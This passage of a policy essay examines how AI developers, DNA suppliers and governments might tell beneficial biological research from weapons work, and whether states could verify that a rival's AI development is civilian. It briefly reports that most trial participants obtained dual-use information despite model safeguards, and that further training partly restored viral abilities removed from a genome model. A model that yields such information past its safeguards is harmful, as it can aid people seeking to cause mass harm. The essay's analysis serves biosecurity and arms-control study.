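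Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than depend on a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. A volunteer who maintains widely used software but cannot pass an American company's identity check may have no other way to get comparable help.

Trusted access, together with any withheld model releases, therefore gives approved defenders a head start of perhaps half a year. Its value depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find and get the fixes to users. A browser maker can send out an update within weeks, though the Firefox experiment suggests even this may be too slow. A hospital that takes a year to update its equipment will still be running the flawed software when anyone can download a model capable of attacking it.

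## Can beneficial biological research with AI be told from weapons work?

In cyber work, reporting a flaw to the software's maker is one of the better signs of good faith, but a biologist who discovers how a virus could become more dangerous has nobody equivalent to tell. A vaccine may take years to develop and distribute, and publishing the discovery in the meantime could help an attacker.

### Advice and design

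Biologists use two kinds of AI model. A general model, such as Claude or GPT, answers questions in ordinary language. It can explain a technique, suggest why an experiment failed or help plan the next one. A developer that runs the model can read users' requests and may be able to infer something about what they are trying to do.

Developers train specialised models mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes. Such a model may predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a new molecule. The input might be only a string of letters standing for a protein's building blocks, so it reveals even less about the user's purpose. Many specialised models are also free to download, and developers don't see the requests made to downloaded copies. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues,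 2026), makes separate recommendations for general and specialised models. The boundary isn't firm, though, because a general model can operate a specialised one for a user who wouldn't know how.

Beneficial and harmful biology often start from the same questions. Vaccine developers need to know which changes in a virus would let it escape immunity. Designers of diagnostic tests need to know which changes would make a test miss an infection, and scientists who assess threats ask whether an animal virus could begin to spread among people. The answers could also help someone trying to create a pathogen with those properties. Beneficial and harmful projects differ in what the scientists do with the answers, and often in whether they need to make the altered organism.

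### What the capability tests measure

If only trained virologists could act on a model's advice, developers could concentrate on a fairly small group of people with known employers. They would have to worry about almost anyone's purposes if models gave novices the same ability.

Discussion of this question usually starts with the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the best model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. Each question, they write, lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024, so luck does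 not explain a high score.

But the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question was also written by someone who already understands the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

Scores also depend on the format of the questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model beat the average human score of 40% on 350 unpublished laboratory questions about virology. But all of them scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates, on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

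The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer in November, places the model among the highest scorers on the Virology Capabilities Test. The developer used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images. It also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. This second test is closer to weapons work, but it still measures knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could carry out the work.

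### Two trials with novices

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some participants could use several leading models and the internet, while others could use only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

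The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so the participants were not getting the models' best performance. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

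| Completed the central tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed figures were 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77. Refusals are unlikely to explain the poor result, because the researchers had arranged to use models without safety classifiers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone do them.

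The models may still have helped. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

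The two trials are compatible, because models helped a great deal when the task was to work out an answer and much less when it required delicate work by hand. Neither trial shows what a novice could do at the end of 2026, because both used models from mid-2025 and models have improved greatly since then. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process. Both trials left out trained scientists, who might gain more from a model because they can recognise a wrong answer.

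### What somebody's credentials reveal

An established employer is useful evidence of an applicant's purpose, because an attacker with no scientific position would struggle to document a believable project. The applicant's colleagues can also see at least part of her work, and she has a career to lose. But requiring an established employer disadvantages some honest people, such as the founder of a tiny company or a scientist whose university is unfamiliar to a foreign AI developer.

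Biosafety approval does little to establish a project's purpose. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as reducing the risk of unintentional exposure or release, and separately defines biosecurity as preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. A university's biosafety committee mainly assesses whether the laboratory can contain the organism, and a weapons programme would want good containment too, if only to protect its staff. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, proposed in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to strengthen these committees and extend its biosafety rules to all biohazards. These changes should reduce accidents. For judging purpose, the committee's paperwork is more useful than its verdict, because it contains a description of the project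 from before the work began.

Funding also creates written records. Under the U.S. Government's policy, the lead scientist on a federally funded project must state in writing whether it might involve certain dangerous experiments, and key staff must disclose support from other sources. A review board may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. If it audited that many at random, someone who made one false statement a year for five years would have about a 76% chance of being audited at least once, though an auditor might still believe a well-written lie. Penalties include losing current federal funding and being barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. That would seriously harm most academics but hardly affect a rich private backer.

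These three checks together provide less evidence than they seem to, because they are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of honest applicants and 30% of dishonest ones work at a recognised laboratory. Learning that an applicant works at one then divides the odds that she is dishonest by 3. If biosafety approval and a grant were independent evidence of the same strength, all three together would divide the odds by 27. But people who work at recognised laboratories usually have the other two as well, so all three together may divide the odds by little more than 3.

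### Comparing requests with a declared project

A developer could also compare what a scientist asks a model with the project she has declared, much as the judges in the whaling case compared Japan's catches with its research plan. If she has registered a project on diagnostic tests but keeps asking how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the developer would have reason to ask her why. Her requests are better evidence than her job title because they concern what she is doing.

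However, honest research changes direction. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict what they will show. Her comment comes from a report in the journal *Science*, carried in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Too strict a comparison would flag many people who had merely found something interesting. A dishonest scientist, meanwhile, can describe her project so broadly that nearly any request fits. The International Court of Justice had years of catch figures and publications, while a developer may have an afternoon's conversation, and has nothing if the scientist runs a specialised model on her own computer.

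### DNA orders

Whichever AI model someone uses, they may eventually need physical material. Many companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that do the same. A supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Earlier American guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify that anyone receiving a sequence of concern is legitimate, and keep records of the transfer.

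*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the US government made the screening of synthetic DNA orders, previously voluntary, a condition of federal funding. Federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must screen orders and verify customers' identities. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of research rules, gives the NIH deadlines as 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for machines.

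A DNA order that matches a dangerous sequence is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because a vaccine laboratory may need part of the same genome as an attacker. The supplier can use matches to decide which orders to ask about, but it then has to judge the customer's identity and explanation, with the same difficulties as an AI developer. Unlike vetting by developers, screening orders can catch a person who used a downloaded model that nobody was monitoring.

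Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thinks a determined buyer could still get around the sequence check. Gronvall warned that it leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the agency in charge would get enough money.

The policy also covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with text that already exists. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would test suppliers' defences. Such a rule might reach further than American law normally does.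 Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to the American market, without any treaty.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. They gave up little by signing, because the work would fall on DNA suppliers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA companies also signed. Their support is more telling because their companies would have to do the screening, although the law would also bind any competitors that don't screen now.

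### Insiders

An insider can pass most of these checks without lying, because she has a real job, a grant and an approved reason to handle the pathogen. She may have decided to cause harm years after anyone vetted her.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, his employers could not have judged his intent from his roughly two decades of respectable defence work.

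Checks on insiders therefore have to cover conduct in the laboratory, such as whether stocks match the records and whether colleagues know what each experiment is for. AI could make these checks harder. A trained scientist needs less technical help than the novices in the two trials, but without AI she might have to ask a colleague for it, and the colleague might wonder why. A model can answer the same question without anyone at her institute noticing. This is a guess, since neither trial looked at it, but it suggests that testing only novices could miss part of the risk.

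### State programmes

A government that wanted biological weapons could give everyone involved genuine credentials. It could employ the scientists, appoint the biosafety committee, fund the research and make its own DNA. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat institutes were officially civilian. An AI developer abroad would see a well-qualified applicant from a public institute with a sensible vaccine project, and the applicant might be an honest scientist who didn't know what her results would be used for.

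U.S. Government policy uses location and affiliation as proxies for intent. It bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research elsewhere abroad by people or institutions of concern, regardless of the project's aim. This rule is easy to apply and avoids arguments over each project. However, it also denies funding to honest scientists, including people who might give early warning of an outbreak, and it does nothing about programmes that states fund themselves.

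The same policy offers a faster review for research that is critical to American national security and whose potential benefits exceed its risks. That is reasonable for a government that expects to need vaccines quickly. A rival that distrusted American biodefence might still see the faster review as an exemption for secret work, and the policy gives foreign governments no way to check.

### Dangerous gain-of-function research

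Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, easier to transmit or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to write new rules. Agencies missed the order's deadlines for the rules, as Reason (2025) reported, and the policy appeared in July 2026.

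| Life-science research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Work that could turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent board finds that it is not |
| Work involving countries, institutions or people of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky work in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

The policy names seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it evade immunity or detection, and recreating an extinct one. It covers any experiment that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them. So a scientist who wanted only a better vaccine can't defend an experiment by saying she never meant to make the virus more transmissible. The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions likewise makes no exception for benign intent.

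In other respects it is much less like a category ban. An experiment counts only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh those consequences against any contribution to medical countermeasures. They therefore still have to judge what the research is for and what it might achieve. This is harder than confirming that an explosion took place, which seismologists can usually do, because experts may disagree for months over whether an experiment that nobody has done carries a substantial risk.

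Supporters of the rule mostly fear that a dangerous pathogen will escape by accident, and a leaked virus is just as infectious if the scientists meant well. Doubt about scientists' intentions was not the main reason for the rule. The policy also states more broadly that some research has risks its benefits cannot justify. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, added that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

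Many microbiologists objected to how much the rule covers. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that stopping such broadly defined research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

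The policy partly addresses this concern by not prohibiting essential medical products or countermeasures and by excluding outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. But the critics have a fair point, given the record so far. About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. According to 虎嗅网, some of the others studied antibodies and did not directly use a pathogen.

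Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. Later that month, Harvard Medical School still listed the NIH guidance as pending, and the paused projects had not resumed. The prohibition does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work they do with other funds.

The policy also leaves out most AI work. It exempts purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. This boundary is sensible because inspectors have to recognise it, and a living organism is easier to define than a dangerous calculation. But publishing a design already makes it available to people outside the federal funding system. For now, the White House plans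 only to have an interagency group monitor the field.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged researchers not to create one unless convincing evidence showed that it would be safe. Several of them had previously worked towards mirror cells. The group feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria would not control them. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

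Mirror life suits a category ban unusually well because nobody has made a mirror organism, no industry depends on one, and chemists could tell one from ordinary life without knowing its purpose. The 38 scientists also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since some may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

Some scientists consider a ban on creating mirror cells premature. It is also hard to decide how early in the process a rule should apply, because the intermediate steps may be useful in themselves. Banning only the final step would protect that research, but it would also let people do nearly all the work of making a mirror cell. Waiting could make a limit harder to agree on, because laboratories and companies may by then have invested in work it would prohibit.

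A footnote to the July 2026 policy's list of prohibited outcomes bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. When 虎嗅网 published its report in September, no government had passed a law against the research.

### Leaving viral data out of training

Some developers have applied a category rule to a model's training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a genome model called Evo 2 in February 2025. It trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, so that the model would be poor at working with such viruses, whoever used it. This approach doesn't require vetting users, which is particularly helpful with a model that anyone can download.

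The exclusion also denies the same ability to vaccine designers and people who track outbreaks. Its protection is incomplete, too. Later experiments with Evo 2 suggested that further training could restore some of what had been removed. Results with language models were more encouraging. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of fairly small models and found that considerable further training did not easily bring the knowledge back. However, the models could still use such information if someone supplied it with the question.

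A milder alternative is to keep the riskiest data in controlled collections and let approved scientists train models on them. This would preserve more of the benefit, but somebody would have to decide whose project was genuine from the same evidence about employers, approvals and funding, a problem that exclusion avoids. Controls would also work best for data that scientists have yet to produce, because nobody can recall the viral genomes already in public databases.

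In late 2026, American gain-of-function policy still largely left developers to choose which data to train on, since training a model is computational research. A developer that trains on data others have excluded and publishes its model can undo much of their restraint.

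## Can one state verify that another's AI development is civilian?

An AI developer can ask a scientist for more documents or refuse her access if it doubts her account of her project, but a government that doubts a rival's account of its AI programme can inspect the programme only with the rival's permission. The rival may refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

### Why states refuse inspection

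The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace such refusals to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Inspectors have to look closely to learn anything useful about a technology with low distinguishability. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, close inspection also reveals much that is unrelated to the agreement. Someone checking that a factory makes no armed drones, for example, would learn how many unarmed ones it could supply in a war, and perhaps how the company designs its power systems.

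Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these changed character over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Few obstacles to agreement |
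| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Narrow agreements or intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Hardly any agreements |

The record fits these predictions fairly well. The last group produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. States accepted nuclear safeguards partly because inspectors at a reactor learn little about the host's tanks. However, Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, and some of the groups are small. The last group also includes motor vehicles, which few governments have probably ever wanted to limit. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal.

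The rocket case is the most useful here because how easily civilian and military programmes could be told apart changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American analysts knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites. Washington asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

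By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened silos, so American analysts could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles. Better satellites and rough nuclear parity probably helped too, but in a 1971 intelligence estimate, American analysts emphasised the differences between the rockets and between their sites. Observers still could not tell how much missile designers learned from a satellite launch, a concern the Security Council later had about North Korea.

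By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, both armed forces and companies depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the Space Shuttle. The United States struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was civilian, and was unwilling to open its space systems to inspectors.

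### Which group AI belongs to

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group. They think military and civilian systems will look alike, and that any sign of a system's use will be hidden in its code. States would hesitate to reveal that code because so many of their other weapons and products would depend on AI. They suggest that agreements should instead cover what states do with AI, though other states could then respond only after a violation.

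This is a forecast, not a finding of the study. The 24 technologies do not include AI, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons. The forecast seems too pessimistic about what outsiders can see. Developers train the largest models in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that these sites need a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment, and depend on a concentrated chip supply chain. Daley contrasts missile silos, which observers can find and count, with a fermenter that might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre seems more like the silo because of its size and power supply.

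But a state can't tell what a data centre is for just by seeing it. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips can serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its owner can switch from one to another by loading different software, without changing anything visible to a satellite.

Where AI belongs in the table therefore depends on what an agreement prohibits. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to distinguish military development from civilian development that looks the same, so Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified. If states only had to declare training runs above a certain size, inspectors would need to tell large runs from small ones, which is much easier. Integration is high in both cases, so inspections would still reveal more than the agreement required.

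### The same models, chips and staff

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI "unusually small". Its list of military systems includes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for tasks such as targeting and writing reports, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both are based on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download. An inspector who had watched Meta train Llama would have seen no sign that developers would adapt it for two rival armed forces.

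Armed forces also buy access to closed models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American defence and intelligence agencies used the company's Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic also made custom models for national security customers. A custom model might give an inspector some evidence of military use, but much of the work of developing it would usually be the same as for the civilian version.

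Civilian and military AI work also share staff. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military programmes recruit civilian AI researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. An inspector who asked for a list of military personnel would miss most of the people whose work the armed forces use.

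In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to compare AI with nuclear technology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought arrangements modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might not suit AI, partly because private companies lead its development. The report also describes the Pentagon's strategy as "AI-First", meaning rapid adoption of AI throughout the armed forces. If the strategy succeeds, the armed forces will integrate AI further, and inspecting almost any AI system could expose something military.

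### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A company can try to keep its model out of some military work. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to an April 2026 order from the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the department asked to use Claude without restriction for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He had no objection in principle to other military work.

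In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the D.C. Circuit, his department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic. Todd Blanche of the US Justice Department argued that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

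Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. She called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

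On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

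Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company that was only pretending to care about the two limits would probably have given way, so Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it was sincere. But this does little to reassure a foreign government, because the limits still allowed most military work, including operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei also reports that the department said it would only contract with companies that accept "any lawful use", so it could buy the forbidden uses from another company.

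Amodei adds that the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove the safeguards. American officials often argue that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government. A Chinese official could point to this threat and make a similar argument about American companies. But Anthropic refused publicly and won one of its two cases, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same.

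### Military-civil fusion in China

China's government has made the overlap between civilian and military technology an official aim. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 and became head of a commission to oversee it in 2017. The policy is meant to help the armed forces draw on companies and universities, and to pass useful military technology back to the civilian economy. China's national AI plan, also from 2017, applied the policy to AI.

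Many American officials conclude that any advanced technology sold to a Chinese company may reach the army. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought this risk was often exaggerated. They argued that American accounts tended to treat China's ambitions as achievements, and that China's policy partly imitated the Pentagon's work with private companies.

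China's policy of military-civil fusion is a reason to think it more likely that a Chinese AI laboratory does some military work. But the policy applies to the whole country, so it does not help an outsider tell which laboratories do. A Chinese analyst who read about the Pentagon's contracts would have much the same difficulty with American companies.

### What inspectors could establish

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check on each other's AI work, even if one tried to cheat.

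Inspectors could begin by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Later, a server might check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

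Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while several small data centres can work together as one large one. An inventory would show the most computing power a country could have, but not how the chips were being used. It would also have to account for chips that had already gone missing. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

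States could also declare their large training runs and account for the remaining computing time. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can prove what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, the remaining 300,000 are too few to hide a training run that needs 2 million. But a state could hide the run by splitting it across seven such sites, which would have 2.1 million unexplained hours in total. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country, including at fairly small sites.

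Inspectors could check a state's declaration by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted and comparing the results. This would reveal the content of the work, and sometimes its purpose. Thousands of labelled images of tanks in the training data would be strong evidence of a military aim, but ordinary text and code would reveal almost nothing about the aim. Building a data centre that both Washington and Beijing trusted would also be difficult.

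A less intrusive option is to try to classify the work from outside, for instance by using power consumption to tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a government trying to disguise its activities. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send out a model's answers but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, but this would not show whether the answers were for military or civilian use.

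Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a more ambitious approach. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would confirm selected facts about its work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the rest. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. Both sides would have to trust the factories that made these processors, so Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

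1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance is 63% with 1,000 altered devices, but only about 10% with 100. Training a large model in secret would require many altered devices, whereas a single one might be enough to steal a finished model.

Even a perfect device of this kind would reveal very little about purpose. Aarne and Petrie considered whether it could detect that a chip was operating a military drone and shut the chip down. They concluded that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, much less whether the drone "is dropping packages or bombs". The chip receives numbers from cameras and sensors and sends numbers back. Whether the drone carries packages or bombs, it has to recognise a place, fly there and release its load.

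| Check | Existence | Scale | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Yes, for tracked chips | Upper limit only | No | No |
| Accounting for declared runs | Yes, at known sites | Yes | Very little | No |
| Repeating part of the work | Declared work only | Yes | Yes, for the part repeated | Sometimes |
| Classifying work from outside | At known sites | Roughly | Training or running a model | No |
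| Hardware guarantees | On chips that have them | Yes | Selected facts | Hardly ever |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

People are the best source of evidence about a model's purpose, because an engineer may know who asked for it and why. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim, and defectors revealed far more about the Soviet Biopreparat institutes than the equipment there did. But a state can't count on a defector coming forward when it needs one, and a government can hide its military plans for a model from the engineers who train it.

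Most of the technical methods would also need years of research before anyone could use them. Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centres could often take their place in the meantime, provided governments wanted an agreement badly enough to grant that access.

### When better monitoring is also better spying

Daley doubts that better technology alone will solve the access problem. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let it be monitored. Neither state would have to limit its AI development, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

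Even simple reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. An intelligence agency could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. That AI would help it learn other things besides whether a state had cheated, so each state has to consider what a rival might eventually learn from the data as well as what it can learn today.

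In Daley's account, this can start a vicious circle. A state worried about spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks make spying easier, so the first state becomes even more reluctant to share data.

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results of seismic measurements. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

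Daley's circle is plausible but not inevitable. His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can see exactly what information stays in its data centres and what leaves through each channel. The 1976 agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions included a crude version of this by letting the host keep one of the visitors' two sets of instruments. Daley admits that nobody knows whether a modern version would work against a determined state. He also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before they settle their negotiating positions.

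Some states also benefit from letting a rival inspect them. In the 1960s West German officials feared that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. A state with a modest AI programme might reason the same way, but one that expected a large and lasting lead would have much less reason to allow inspections that would warn its rival.

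The agreement Daley describes would also need regular updating. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and a finished model can sometimes do more when given more time on each problem. A training run below the limit could then produce a model the limit was meant to catch.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted chip exports without an agreement. Until 2022 it relied heavily on a purpose test. American companies could sell powerful AI chips to most Chinese customers, but needed a licence if the buyer was a military organisation or planned a military use.

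Restrictions on selling chips to military users were hard to enforce. In 2022, researchers at CSET found 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchasing records. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the military had generally bought them through Chinese intermediaries. An exporter could therefore honestly report a civilian customer and still supply the military.

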